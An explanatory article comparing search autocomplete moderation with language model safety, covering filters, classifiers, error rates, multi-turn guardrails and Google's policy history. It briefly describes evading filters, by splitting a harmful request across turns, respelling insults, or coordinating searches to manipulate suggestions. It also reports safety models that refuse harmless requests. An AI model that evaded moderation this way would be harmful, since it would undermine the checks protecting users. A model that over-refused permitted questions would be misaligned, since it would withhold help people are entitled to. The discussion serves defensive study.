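# Lessons from search engine autocomplete moderation for language model safety

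## How does search autocomplete work, and how does a language model resemble it?

Autocomplete is a search engine feature that suggests ways to finish a query while the user is still typing it. The text already typed is the prefix, and each full query offered is a suggestion. The large search engines have had the feature since the late 2000s. In 2018 Google estimated that autocomplete reduced typing by about 25 percent and showed many billions of suggestions a day. Google calls suggestions "predictions" because it intends the feature to help people finish a search they already had in mind, not to propose a new one.

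Most suggestions come from other people's searches, which include insults, rumours, pornography and much else that a stranger would not want to see suggested. Writing from inside Microsoft, Hazen, Olteanu and colleagues (2020) describe in *On the Social and Technical Challenges of Web Search Autosuggestion Moderation* how unchecked suggestions can defame a person, repeat a stereotype or spread a falsehood. Search companies therefore suppress some suggestions, which means they keep them off the list but still let users type the same queries in full.

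Like search autocomplete, a language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini, continues a piece of text. Its developers also have to keep some continuations from reaching people, a problem search companies started working on more than a decade earlier. Whether their experience can help language model developers depends on how similarly the two technologies work.

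### From keystroke to list

Autocomplete suggestions come from the query log, the search engine's record of what people have typed. Gulli (2013) explained in *A deeper look at autosuggest* that Bing, when he managed the feature's development, stored these queries in a trie, a tree in which each branch stands for a letter. The queries "amex" and "america" share the path a-m-e and then split. When a user types "ame", the program follows that path, and every stored query that continues from it becomes a candidate. The program repeats this with each new letter, so the list changes as the user types. In Google's example, going from "san f" to "san fe" drops San Francisco and brings up San Fernando.

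The system then ranks the candidates. The simplest rule, called Most Popular Completion, is to return the few queries beginning with the given prefix that people have searched for most often. *Efficient Neural Query Auto Completion* (2020) uses it as a baseline. The rule works when future searches resemble past ones, but often they don't. A query about Halloween costumes, for example, should rank higher in October than its total for the year would place it. *Seasonality Based Reranking of E-commerce Autocomplete Using Natural Language Queries* (2023) reviews a series of attempts to fix this problem. In one, Shokouhi and Radinsky proposed in 2012 to replace each query's past count with a forecast computed from its history.

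Commercial engines combine popularity with many other signals. According to Gulli, Bing could add a suddenly popular query to its tree within 5 to 15 minutes, and it weighed freshness, how many people had submitted a query, how often users had picked it from the list, and several hundred other signals. Google's help page for autocomplete lists the query's language, the location it comes from, trending interest and the user's past searches as factors. Someone in California who types "driving test" gets different suggestions from someone in Ontario, whose suggestions use the Canadian spelling "centre".

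Before the list appears, Google's automated systems try to filter out suggestions that are hateful, sexually explicit or dangerous, among other things. Staff later remove what those systems missed, and Google said in a 2020 post that they also remove close variants of the offending suggestion. In 2018, Google typically showed up to ten suggestions on a desktop computer and up to five on a phone.

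To see how the steps work together, suppose the town of Millbrook has just closed its bridge, a user there types "millbrook b", and the search engine has room for three suggestions. Suppose also that each query's score is the number of searches for it in the previous 30 days plus 50 times the number in the last hour.

| Stored query | Previous 30 days | Last hour | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| millbrook bakery | 9,000 | 12 | 9,600 |
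| millbrook bus times | 6,000 | 8 | 6,400 |
| millbrook beach | 3,000 | 4 | 3,200 |
| millbrook bridge closed | 500 | 300 | 15,500 |
| millbrook bridge sabotage | 20 | 160 | 8,020 |

Ranked by monthly counts alone, the suggestions would be the bakery, the bus times and the beach. The scores instead rank "millbrook bridge closed" first, although people searched for the bakery eighteen times as often over the month. The bakery is second, and "millbrook bridge sabotage", a rumour that began an hour ago, is third. Google's filter is meant to remove this sort of candidate, an unconfirmed story that follows a news event and has little reliable content about it. Removing it moves the bus times up to third. Users can still search for the sabotage story by typing the word themselves.

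When a filter removes an autocomplete suggestion, the next one down moves up, and the replacement is not always neutral. Hazen and colleagues illustrate this with a polarising public figure and a prefix made of the person's name and "is". Before filtering, the suggestions describe the person as a liar, a joke, evil and a moron. Afterwards, they include "awesome", "king" and "great". The search engine now appears to be praising the person, although nobody there decided to do so.

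### Suggestions that nobody typed

Suggestions are usually queries that real people have submitted, but Google also predicts single words and phrases, drawing on wording patterns across the web as well as past searches. Google's 2020 post gives the example of a user who types a long, clumsy query asking what the thing at the front of something is called. Hardly anyone has searched for that whole string, but plenty of people have searched for "the front of a ship" or "the front of a car", so Google can offer those endings.

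*Efficient Neural Query Auto Completion* describes one way to generate suggestions. The program takes the last word of the prefix, finished or not, looks up the most frequent query endings that start with it, and puts the earlier words back in front. *Neural Methods for Effective, Efficient, and Exposure-Aware Information Retrieval* (2020) proposes a similar method for rare prefixes and calls the results "synthetic". A suggestion is therefore weak evidence that anyone ever searched for it.

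In 2020, Microsoft's *Introducing the next wave of AI at Scale innovations in Bing* announced that a language model would generate whole phrases for long queries as the user typed, where the older system could finish only the current word. Suggestions for common prefixes still came from past queries. Microsoft's March 2025 documentation, *How Bing delivers search results*, still mentions language generation trained on sets of queries. Autocomplete and language models therefore partly overlap, since some autocomplete suggestions have come from language models for years, though these models write only a few words at a time.

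### How a language model continues text

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until it picks a special token that marks the end. Google's *Learn about generative AI* gives the example of "Harry" followed by a blank, which a model might fill with "Styles" or "Potter".

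Suppose that after the text "Millbrook bridge is", the model gives "closed" a probability of 60 percent, "open" 30 percent and "old" 10 percent, ignoring the thousands of less likely tokens. The program draws one at random in those proportions. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws less likely tokens. The program raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while 0.5 changes them to roughly 78, 20 and 2 percent. At 0, the program always takes the most likely token.

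The probabilities come from training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes this process at Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude. In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in books, news articles, computer code and forum conversations. Predicting well takes more than remembering phrases. For example, to continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, a model needs some way to multiply. This stage produces a base model, which will continue any document, including unpleasant ones.

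To turn a base model into an assistant, developers lay out the text as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, put the user's request in the user's turn, and have the model continue from the start of the assistant's turn. A base model can already do this roughly, since a helpful reply is a likely continuation of a dialogue with a helpful assistant. Further training makes accurate and helpful replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. The part of this training that teaches the model to decline or soften harmful outputs is called safety training, and a reply that declines is called a refusal. Safety training changes which text the model is likely to produce, while autocomplete's filter works on candidates that already exist. Developers can also put separate filters around the model.

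*The persona selection model*, Anthropic's shorter account for general readers, compares the pre-trained model to "an incredibly sophisticated autocomplete engine". Anthropic is fairly confident that this picture still explains a good part of how assistants behave after later training. It is less sure that the picture is complete, or that it will hold as developers make that training longer and more intensive, which they already did on a large scale in 2025.

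### The two side by side

| | Autocomplete | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the text | Mostly stored queries, with some assembled or generated endings | New text, written token by token from patterns learned in training |
| Length | Usually a few words | Anything from a word to many pages |
| Can the company list the outputs in advance? | Largely, where suggestions are stored queries | No |
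| Does the same input give the same output? | Usually, for the same user, place and moment | Often not |
| How the output reads | As a question or topic to look up | As an answer |

The row about listing outputs matters most to a moderator. Search queries average four or five words, and the stored ones sit in an enormous but finite database that staff can search, sort and label before any user types a letter. A language model has no such list of outputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible strings 100 tokens long has about 470 digits. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to review, and blocking one bad answer word for word does not block its paraphrases.

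Language models are also less repeatable than autocomplete. Autocomplete's lists vary with place, history and the news, but when those are fixed, it ranks stored queries by score. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) tested two small models by giving them identical prompts repeatedly. At temperature 0.7, almost every run gave a new answer, as expected from random sampling. At temperature 0, where randomness should play no part, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini still produced distinct outputs in about 24 percent of runs and Meta's llama3.1-8b in about 9 percent. The answers shared most of their words, so many of the differences were probably slight.

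The remaining variation comes from rounding. Because computers round numbers, the order in which they add them can change the last digits, and that order can depend on how many requests a server handles together. According to *The hidden math bug that makes AI unpredictable*, 1,000 identical requests to a far larger model produced 80 different answers in the tests for Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The answers were all identical for the first 102 tokens and then diverged. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes how a tiny early difference can grow in models that reason at length before they answer, sometimes enough to affect accuracy. One acceptable reply from a language model is therefore weaker evidence for a tester than one acceptable list of suggestions from a search engine.

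A language model's output also reads more like a statement of fact than an autocomplete prediction does. Google says its predictions "aren't assertions of facts or opinions", but concedes that people may take them that way. The suggestion "millbrook bridge sabotage" leaves open whether there was any sabotage, and the user has to run the search and read something to find out. A language model asked why the bridge closed will state a reason, which may be invented. Google warns on its help page that a model might name the winner of an Olympic gymnastics event that has not yet taken place. A refusal also affects the user more than a suppressed suggestion does, because it withholds what the user came for, while a missing suggestion only means some extra typing.

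Google is connecting autocomplete more closely to AI-written answers. In May 2026, Google's *A new era for AI Search* introduced a redesigned search box with AI-written suggestions that the company describes as going "beyond autocomplete", a change also reported in Axios' *Google unveils broad new push to put AI everywhere* (2026). That month Google was also testing longer suggestions that open directly onto an expanded AI Overview, the summary a language model writes above the search results, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Autocomplete With AI Overview Search Icon* (2026). A test in June put autocomplete inside AI Mode, Google's conversational form of search, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Ask Anything Box With Autocomplete* (2026). By November, Google was phasing out the search button on its homepage in favour of AI controls, Mehta (2026)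 reported in *Google’s homepage is losing its iconic ‘Google Search’ button*. When a suggestion opens directly onto an AI-written answer, the suggestion's wording becomes the language model's prompt.

### Harm in the combination and harm in the setting

A blocklist stops outputs that contain listed words or phrases. In both autocomplete and language models, it will miss compositional harm, which comes from combining words or steps that are each harmless alone. Hazen and colleagues give the example of the suggestion "girls should play softball". There is nothing wrong with girls playing softball, but as a completion of "girls should play", the suggestion hints that baseball is for boys. With a language model, the harmless pieces can also be separate requests spread over a conversation.

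Contextual harm depends on who is named, who reads the text, and when and where they read it. In an American bar, a "black and tan" is a layered beer drink, but in Ireland the phrase recalls the notoriously brutal force sent to put down the independence movement. People there use it mainly as a term of abuse.

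## Why can harmless words make a harmful suggestion?

"Serial killer" followed by a name is an ordinary query if the person murdered several people, but it is probably defamatory if the person has no criminal record. Only the name differs, so a filter that uses the words alone cannot identify the defamatory one. Hazen and colleagues conclude that a search engine would need to check a trusted database of facts before showing such a suggestion.

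In many other cases, too, the harm depends on something outside the text. The field also has no standard definition of a bad suggestion. Hazen and colleagues count a suggestion as bad if it is unexpectedly offensive, discriminatory or biased, or if it may promote deceit, misinformation or other harmful content. They took examples from Bing's query log, the press, earlier research and their own use of search engines, and sorted them into overlapping categories. In the table below, italics mark the words that autocomplete would add, and the last column gives the likely result of checking the query against a list of offensive words.

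| Kind | Example | Would the list stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful speech | refugees should *not be allowed here* | No |
| Illicit activity | should I try *heroin* | Yes, if it includes drug names |
| Misinformation | climate change *is not proven* | No |
| Stereotype | girls are *bad at math* | No |
| Adult content | how to find *porn videos* | Yes |
| Painful subjects | what is it like *to lose a child* | No |

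A rule against insulting people would catch a few more harmful suggestions, but it would miss those with other targets, such as "bipolar disorder is a fraud" and "nasa is a joke", both from the same collection.

### When the prefix makes the difference

Autocomplete may suggest "why do teens commit suicide" to someone who has typed only "why do teens" and wants to know why they sleep so late. A worried parent might well search for the full phrase, but Hazen and colleagues class the suggestion as a problem of context because this user typed nothing about suicide. They give "can you purchase", completed with "a gun online", as another example.

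In *When Are Search Completion Suggestions Problematic?*, Olteanu, Diaz and Kazai (2020) studied this effect through experiments with crowd workers, who do short paid tasks online. Starting from real query logs, they varied the prefix (the part of the query already typed), the user's supposed aim and the list of suggestions. They then compared suggestions that workers found problematic in themselves with those that workers found problematic only after a particular prefix. The workers identified a wide range of problematic suggestions, including many that depended on context.

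That finding matters for how companies collect training data. An annotator who sees "why do teens commit suicide" on its own will probably mark it as acceptable. A filter trained on that label will let the suggestion through after any prefix. Olteanu and colleagues warn of such blind spots.

Data & Society's *Data Voids* (2018) describes search terms for which the relevant material is scarce, missing or deeply problematic. These overlap with subjects that hardly anyone searches for. Far fewer people search for or write about underwater basket weaving than basketball, for example. In autocomplete, a rare prefix has few competing queries, so a small group can change the suggestions by repeatedly searching for the same thing. If a prefix normally draws 20 searches a month, 30 coordinated ones may be enough to take the top place.

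Some harmlessly worded queries lead people to harmful pages. "Black on white crime" contains no offensive words, but white supremacist groups had promoted the phrase online. According to *The Case for Voter-Centered Audits of Search Engines During Political Elections* (2020), Dylann Roof's path to killing nine Black people in their church began with a Google search for it. Hazen and colleagues argue that a search engine should not suggest any query whose results are violent, illegal or malicious sites, however innocent its wording. To apply that rule, the search engine has to check the results as well as the suggestion.

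### Judges who disagree

Companies train filters on examples labeled by people, and people disagree. Whether "is gay" after someone's name is an insult depends on the reader and the person named. Annotators may also be less likely to object to "is corrupt" after the name of a politician they dislike.

Some of the variation in labels comes from things other than the judges' opinions. Thomas, Kazai and colleagues report in *The crowd is made of people* that labels from Bing's crowd judges shifted with the time of day, the day of the week, fatigue and what the judge had just seen. Most of those labels were for the relevance of search results, which is arguably easier to judge than whether a suggestion demeans someone.

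The usual remedy is to ask several judges and go with the majority. This removes random mistakes, but the majority can outvote the only person who recognises the problem. Five American judges would probably all pass "black and tan", and adding one Irish judge would not change the result. Hazen and colleagues question majority agreement for this reason and recommend a more varied group of people to build and run the system.

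Asking for comparisons is another way to get more consistent judgements. Notes on snurb.info from a September 2025 talk describe a project that collected about 47,000 different suggestions from Google and Bing for the names of 352 American politicians. Because bias in a suggestion is often implicit, the researchers had language models compare suggestions in pairs rather than give each one a bias score.

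### Why word lists fail in both directions

Companies learn of some harmful suggestions from user reports, but these come only after users have seen the suggestions, and they reflect who uses the search engine. If most users favour one party, they will report insults to its politicians more often than insults to the other side's. Hazen and colleagues therefore advise moderators to suppress the same form of insult whoever it targets, not only the reported query. Companies may also employ red teams to probe the system for bad suggestions that its developers did not foresee.

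The quickest way to use these finds is a blocklist of highly offensive terms, but few words are offensive in every context. "Scum" is an insult after a person's name and a plain noun in "what is pond scum". Blocking "kill" would suppress the film title "To Kill a Mockingbird" and the search "does vinegar kill mould", and blocking "breast" would suppress searches about breast cancer.

Names make harmful suggestions harder to identify because they can make a harmless query look abusive. "Stupid girl jennifer nettles" looks like abuse of the singer, but "Stupid Girl" is one of her songs. "Judd apatow sick in the head" refers to a book by the film director, and "prince william trash" is probably about refuse collection in Prince William County, Virginia. Hazen and colleagues, who give all three examples, suggest checking a query against a database of songs, books, businesses and other known things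 before suppressing it.

The same blocklists miss many harmful suggestions. Barack Obama's opponents falsely labelled him a Muslim, but a blocklist wouldn't catch that claim because "Muslim" is not an offensive word. "Girls should play softball" is a stereotype that would pass any list. People can also get an insult past the filter by respelling it. Hazen and colleagues found "eediot" and several cruder respellings in Bing's logs, all easy for a person to understand.

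A blocklist can hold whole queries instead of single words. Moderators can then add a reported query immediately, and it stays blocked even if a later version of the main filter would miss it. Such a list doesn't block "pond scum", but it also misses any insult that nobody has reported yet.

Templates cover more cases. A program detects a person's name in the query, then checks whether the rest fits a pattern such as "is [name] [insult]" or "why is [name] so [insult]". With 10 patterns and 500 insulting expressions, moderators cover 5,000 forms of abuse for every name the program can recognise. This works well for common, short queries, but it misses longer and more unusual ones, and someone has to keep writing the rules.

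### Classifiers and close variants

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones, so nobody has to write the rules. Annotators label thousands of queries as harmful or harmless. During training, the program adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs match most of the labels. It then gives any new query a score between 0 and 1, and the company suppresses queries that score above a threshold it chooses.

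Suppose a classifier gives these scores to four suggestions:

| Suggestion | Score |
|---|---|
| millbrook mayor is a crook | 0.97 |
| millbrook mayor corruption trial | 0.62 |
| stupid girl lyrics | 0.58 |
| girls should play softball | 0.03 |

A threshold of 0.9 stops only the insult to the mayor. Lowering it to 0.5 also stops a query about a real trial and one about a song. Stopping the softball suggestion would require a threshold of 0.03, which would also block much of the rest of autocomplete. Moving the threshold trades one kind of mistake for the other, but it can't add information that the classifier lacks. Hazen and colleagues review earlier research that found the same tradeoff in practice. Trained models caught more bad queries than hand-written grammars did, but they also wrongly flagged more good ones.

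Classifiers can miss respelled words. One simple way to catch them is to measure edit distance, the number of single letters someone must add, remove or replace to turn one word into another. "Idiiot" and "idiom" are each one step from "idiot", so a filter that allows one step will catch both, even though "idiom" is harmless. "Eediot" is two steps away, so the same filter will miss it. Allowing two steps would catch it, but would also catch more innocent words.

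Moderators need a different tool, called an embedding, to find queries that are similar in meaning but worded differently. An embedding represents each query as a long list of numbers, which works like a position on a map with hundreds of dimensions. If the program learns the positions from clicks, queries that lead people to the same pages end up close together, even when they share no words, as "mayor crook" and "is the council leader a fraud" might. Once moderators know that one query is harmful, they can inspect those around it. But this search starts from harms someone has already found, so it may miss a new kind of harm that lies far from all of them.

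Human labeling helps most on borderline cases. In active learning, annotators first label the queries the classifier is least certain about, and developers then retrain it on those labels. Annotators would label a query that scores 0.5 but not one that scores 0.03. The softball suggestion would therefore never reach them this way, because the classifier is confidently wrong about it.

### Why a good filter blocks mostly good suggestions

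Even an accurate filter makes many mistakes when what it looks for is rare. Suppose 100 out of 1,000,000 suggestions are harmful, and the filter catches 95 percent of those and wrongly flags only 1 percent of the others.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Shown | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,094 suggestions the filter blocks, 95 are harmful, which is less than 1 percent. The filter still classifies about 99 percent of all suggestions correctly, but a filter that blocked nothing would classify about 99.99 percent correctly, so overall accuracy is nearly useless as a measure here. For half of the blocked suggestions to be harmful, the filter could wrongly block only about one harmless suggestion in 10,500.

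A second filter would unblock most of the harmless suggestions. If it had the same error rates and examined the 10,094 blocked suggestions, about 90 harmful and 100 harmless ones would remain blocked. Nearly half of the blocked suggestions would then be harmful, though five more harmful ones would get through. This calculation assumes that the two filters make unrelated mistakes, but both would probably misjudge "Stupid Girl".

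Users lose little when a suggestion is missing, so search engines can tolerate these mistakes and even suppress entire lists. Under what Hazen and colleagues call an N-strike rule, a search engine shows no suggestions for a prefix if it detects a set number of bad candidates near the top of the list. This keeps bad candidates that the filter missed from moving up to replace the ones it removed. In 2020, neither Google nor Bing offered any suggestions after "jews are", "muslims are" or "catholics are". A chat assistant that refused to discuss any subject that attracts abuse would be of little use to people with ordinary questions about it.

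The invented rate of one in 10,000 is plausible for chat assistants. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) applied word lists to real conversations, and the list of hate terms flagged 0.010 percent of users' messages. The true rate could be higher or lower, since a word list misses some hate and flags some innocent text. The researchers also made the program skip material that users had pasted into long messages, such as books, fiction and computer code. This removed between 21 and 25 percent of the flags for profanity, insults, threats and sexual content, so a large share of what the lists caught was probably not the user's own abuse.

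### From a suggestion to a conversation

Whether a suggested reply is appropriate depends on who will read it as well as on its words. Robertson, Olteanu and colleagues (2021), in *I Can’t Reply with That*, studied the ready-made answers that email programs offer. They give the example of a supervisor who asks what an employee thought of a presentation. "Sweet as! LOL" might do for a friend, but most people would not send it to their boss.

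Language models are harder to moderate than autocomplete because their answers are longer. Suppose a filter checks an answer one sentence at a time and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless sentences. If its mistakes are independent, it has about a 33 percent chance of flagging at least one sentence in a harmless 40-sentence answer. It also misses harm that comes only from the sentences in combination. A filter that checks the whole answer at once avoids both problems, but it may miss one bad sentence among many good ones.

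Models can also complete a harmless prompt with harmful text. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of "The men started to", which a model might continue with "fight and kill each other". Harmful continuations may also be politely worded. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety tests, uses the term "implicit toxicity" for harm that a text conveys through euphemism, sarcasm, metaphor or the reader's knowledge of the world.

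Word filters do little to stop harmful suggestions made with harmless words. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) tested several defences on Pythia-1B, a small language model, and used a separate classifier to score its continuations for implicit toxicity. When the prompts themselves were not toxic, the measured probability of a toxic continuation was 35 percent with no defence and 29 percent with word filtering. The study's own method, which estimates how pieces of training text influence the model's output, reduced it to 15 percent. These figures depend on the classifier, which also misses some toxic text, and Pythia-1B is far weaker than today's chat assistants. Still, the results suggest that changing what a model learns can reduce harm that a word list misses.

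Developers have built filters that check the whole conversation. Meta's Llama Guard, a language model trained as a moderator, classifies both the user's messages and the assistant's replies in context. Qwen3Guard is similar and has a version that checks a reply while the assistant is still producing it. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reviews both. These filters are necessary because a user can split a harmful request into several harmless ones, and checking each message separately will not detect it.

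How well these filters work depends heavily on the test. *LLaVAShield* (2025) introduced a moderation model for conversations that include images, along with 4,484 annotated dialogues covering 60 detailed types of risk. Its developers report strong results, but they generated the unsafe dialogues automatically, and real users may behave differently. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* describes three systems that separated safe from unsafe conversations almost perfectly when the test conversations were synthetic and resembled the training data. It also rejects one existing dataset as a main benchmark because conversation length distorts the comparison, and a filter could score well by using the number of messages to classify conversations.

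*MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a broader test, gave less encouraging results. Its more than 30,000 samples include paired safe and unsafe versions of conversations, so a model can't do well by refusing everything. In some conversations the danger builds up gradually, and in others the same scene serves first a harmless purpose and then a harmful one. The 15 models tested, which handle both text and images, tended either to miss gradual risks or to refuse harmless requests. Five separate safety filters prevented only some of these failures. *LongGuard* (2026) addresses a related weakness, the failure of safety filters on very long texts.

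Whether a text is acceptable depends on the rules of the place where it is posted, and processing more of the conversation does not settle which rules apply. An insult that breaks the rules of a shopping site may be acceptable in the live chat of a video game tournament. Dong, She and colleagues (2026), in *GMP*, tested more than 20 language models as moderators on 3,400 texts. They labelled 2,000 of these separately under the rules of each of four such settings. Models often failed to change their judgements when the rules changed, especially when the rules allowed something that safety training discourages. In the paper's example, a moderator relying on learned patterns would flag a question about pain during masturbation as sexual content, even though it was posted on a health forum that permits sexual topics.

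The other 1,400 texts tested whether models could identify every violation in a text, and most of the unsafe texts contained several. Dong and colleagues used a score called F1, which combines the share of violations a model finds with the share of its flags that are correct. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.79 when they pooled all the violations, but 0.54 when they gave each category equal weight. The pooled score is higher because common categories count for more in it, and the texts contained 575 insults but only 34 cases of drug abuse. A company that looked only at the pooled score would not notice how poorly its moderator handled the rare harms.

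The models in this test date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Three language models labelled the texts to make the answer key, and people decided the cases where all three disagreed. One of the three, Claude Sonnet 4, was also among the best performers in the test, so its high score may partly reflect agreement with its own labels. The labels for the four settings also depend on somebody having already decided what each setting should allow.

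## How did search companies decide what to suppress?

Search companies set their own rules for autocomplete and for years explained little about them publicly. Google added the feature to its main site in 2008 but did not publish its removal policy in its Help Center until 2017. Slate's *Sex, Violence, and Autocomplete Algorithms* (2013) reported that Google's FAQ named pornography, violence, hate speech and copyright infringement as grounds for exclusion. In 2016, Search Engine Land's *Google says it’s not deliberately filtering “Crooked Hillary” suggested search* noted that the help page gave only "policy reasons". Much of the early history therefore comes from journalists who questioned the company or tested the search box.

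### Protected groups and piracy

In 2010 Google launched Google Instant, which loaded results as the user typed, and people noticed which words produced nothing. The company told reporters that it had "a narrow set of removal policies for pornography, violence and hate speech", according to eWeek's *Google Instant Blacklist Attributed to Imperfect Autocomplete*. In 2011, for Search Engine Land's *How Google Instant’s Autocomplete Suggestions Work*, the journalist Danny Sullivan got a longer list that also included piracy, personal information such as phone numbers, and removals required by law.

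Google's hate rule covered only groups on an unpublished list. "I hate my mom" could appear because mothers were not a protected group. The filter blocked "i hate blacks" but not "i hate black girls". In May 2010 Google added nationalities to the list, and "americans are" stopped producing suggestions. It left religions off, reasoning that a nationality refers to people and a religion does not. By that logic, Google might filter "jews are" but not "judaism is".

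Google's own staff found the hate rule confusing. In January 2010, typing "islam is" produced no suggestions, while the same phrase for other religions produced some, including insulting ones. Google told Sullivan that a reviewer had blocked suggestions for "islam is" because they mistakenly believed the hate rule protected religions. When Sullivan checked again in 2011, the filter for nationalities also seemed to be off, and Google was once more suggesting that Americans were fat, lazy and ignorant.

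In December 2010 Google (2010) announced that it would keep terms "closely associated with piracy" out of autocomplete, as one of four measures against copyright infringement. This rule had a different origin, since no embarrassing suggestion had prompted it. Sullivan thought Google was offering an easy gift to film studios and television networks, which were accusing the company of supporting piracy and seeking help from Congress.

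Google began the filtering in January 2011, when it stopped suggesting "BitTorrent", the name of a file-sharing method with many lawful uses, and "RapidShare", a site that stored people's files. People who typed common phrases beginning with "rapid" also stopped getting instant results, according to Search Engine Land's *Google Removes Piracy-Related Terms From Instant Search*. In June, Google added the file host Mediafire but not its direct competitors Hotfile and Fileserve, so the list looked arbitrary, according to TorrentFreak's *Google Expands Piracy-Related Keyword Filter* (2011). All the sites stayed in the search results.

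Google was less willing to help businesses with bad reputations. Jonathan Effrat, a product manager, told Sullivan that the company would not remove suggestions that added "sucks" to a firm's name, because people had legitimate reasons to search for them. Sullivan found this hard to reconcile with the piracy rule, in which Google had decided that it should not prompt people to make certain searches. He argued that search engines should drop every negative suggestion about any person, company or group.

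By 2013 a Google committee was meeting periodically to review complaints and propose changes, which engineers built into the next version of the algorithm. Slate tested autocomplete with 110 words related to sex and 348 verbs for violent acts. The filters sometimes applied the companies' rules badly. Google blocked "how to molest" but completed "how to poison" with "a cat". Both Google and Bing completed some prefixes in ways that pointed towards sexual material involving children, which neither company meant to allow. Bing offered nothing for "homosexual", and Microsoft explained that harmless queries sometimes lead to adult content.

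### Insults beside a person's name

In June 2016, during the American presidential campaign, Google completed "lying" with "Lying Ted", Donald Trump's nickname for Ted Cruz. It did not complete "crooked" with "Crooked Hillary", his nickname for Hillary Clinton, although people searched for the two nicknames about equally often, according to Google's data. The difference led to accusations of political favouritism.

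Google replied that its algorithm was designed not to complete any person's name with "offensive or disparaging" terms. It had made the change "a while ago", after feedback that autocomplete too often suggested hurtful queries about people. A later Google post dates the policy to 2016, so it was probably only months old when the dispute made it public.

The rule worked only when the system recognised a name. Google offered no suggestions for "lying ted cruz" or "crooked hillary clinton", but it did not block "Lying Ted", perhaps because "Ted" alone was ambiguous. The rule also did not cover groups of people.

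This rule applies whether or not the disparaging term is true. Google says it wants to keep people from forming an impression of someone "solely off predictions", and a true suggestion about a person's fraud conviction can create such an impression as easily as a false one. Google therefore doesn't have to check facts about millions of people, but users lose some harmless suggestions. Google acknowledged in 2020 that it was particularly cautious about names and might be blocking suggestions that broke no rule.

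### From "are jews" to a general rule

In December 2016 the journalist Carole Cadwalladr typed "are jews" into Google and got the suggestion "are jews evil". She also got "are women evil" and "are muslims bad". Google removed the first two within hours of hearing about them. It left the third and did not explain why, according to CBS News' *Google changes its anti-Semitic autocomplete suggestions* (2016). According to an article from Santa Clara University, Sullivan told Cadwalladr he had thought Google stopped offering suggestions about religions in 2011.

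The next month, the writer Sarah Kendzior posted screenshots of more suggestions, including "nazis are cool", "Adolf Hitler is my idol" and "the KKK is not racist" (The Daily Dot, 2017). A rule against insulting protected groups covers these suggestions poorly, because they praise the persecutors and never mention the victims.

Later in 2017 Google said it had faced "tough questions" about shocking suggestions and had updated its policy in response. It published the policy and added a link for reporting suggestions. But that November, YouTube, which Google owns, completed "how to have" with phrases about sexually abusing children. A commentator quoted in the BBC's *YouTube investigates 'disturbing' autofill results* thought a coordinated group might have planted the phrases to embarrass the site.

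In February 2018, Wired's *Google Autocomplete Still Makes Vile Suggestions* reported seven bad suggestions from about a dozen searches. After the magazine asked about them, Google removed "white supremacy is good" and "Islamists are evil" but left "white supremacy is right" and "Islamists are terrorists". It also left "feminists are sexist", apparently because the phrase broke no rule. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist then at the University of Utah, asked whether Google could state the principle behind its removals.

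Google widened its autocomplete policies on hate and violence on 20 April 2018, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Autocomplete Search Prediction Changes* (2018). The hate policy had covered race, ethnic origin, religion, disability, gender, age, nationality, veteran status, sexual orientation and gender identity. Google dropped this list and extended the policy to any suggestion that people would reasonably see as hateful or prejudiced towards an individual or group. It also extended the violence policy to suggestions that advocate, glorify or trivialise violence and atrocities, or that disparage victims. Under this wording, Google could remove "Adolf Hitler is my idol" even if it insulted no one.

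Google made two exceptions to the hate policy. It could keep a suggestion if there was a compelling public interest. It could also keep an offensive title if the suggestion made clear that the user wanted a particular work, for instance by including "lyrics" or "book". "Stupid girl lyrics" would qualify, but "stupid girl" followed by a singer's name might not.

The wider rule still depended on what staff considered reasonable, and Google often avoided that judgment by showing no suggestions. Inverse found in 2018 that prefixes such as "gays are" and "black people are" no longer produced any suggestions, good or bad. The Outline was still reporting disturbing suggestions in YouTube's separate search box after the April announcement.

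### Elections, health and grave accusations

In September 2020, less than eight weeks before the American presidential election, Google barred suggestions that could be read as a claim for or against a candidate or party. It also barred claims about how to vote, who may vote, whether polling places are open and whether the election is secure. Google's *Our latest investments in information quality in Search and News* gives "you can vote by phone" and "you can't vote by phone" as examples of suggestions that should not appear.

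Only one of those statements is true in any one place. Google would have to know every state's voting rules, and keep up with changes, to suggest the right one. Suppressing both avoids that work and the risk of a mistake, but voters don't see the correct one either. A senior policy director at Google acknowledged at the time that the rule might block some benign suggestions, according to Vermont Public's *Google Will Block Its Autocomplete Suggestions For Some Election-Related Searches* (2020).

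Google presented its limits on election-related suggestions as part of its work on reliable information. The Next Web's *Google limits election-related search suggestions to avoid bias claims* (2020) connected them to complaints, dating from 2016, that suggestions favoured one candidate. Suppressing political suggestions did not end those complaints. Search Engine Journal reported that in 2024 autocomplete offered nothing about the attempt to assassinate Trump, and that Google blamed the omission on outdated protections against political violence.

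Google's current policy applies seven general rules for Search features to autocomplete, covering dangerous, harassing, hateful, sexually explicit and terrorist content, violence and gore, and vulgar language. It also has four rules specific to autocomplete, including the election rule and the rule on names. The rule on names now also covers private information that could expose someone to harassment, identity theft or fraud.

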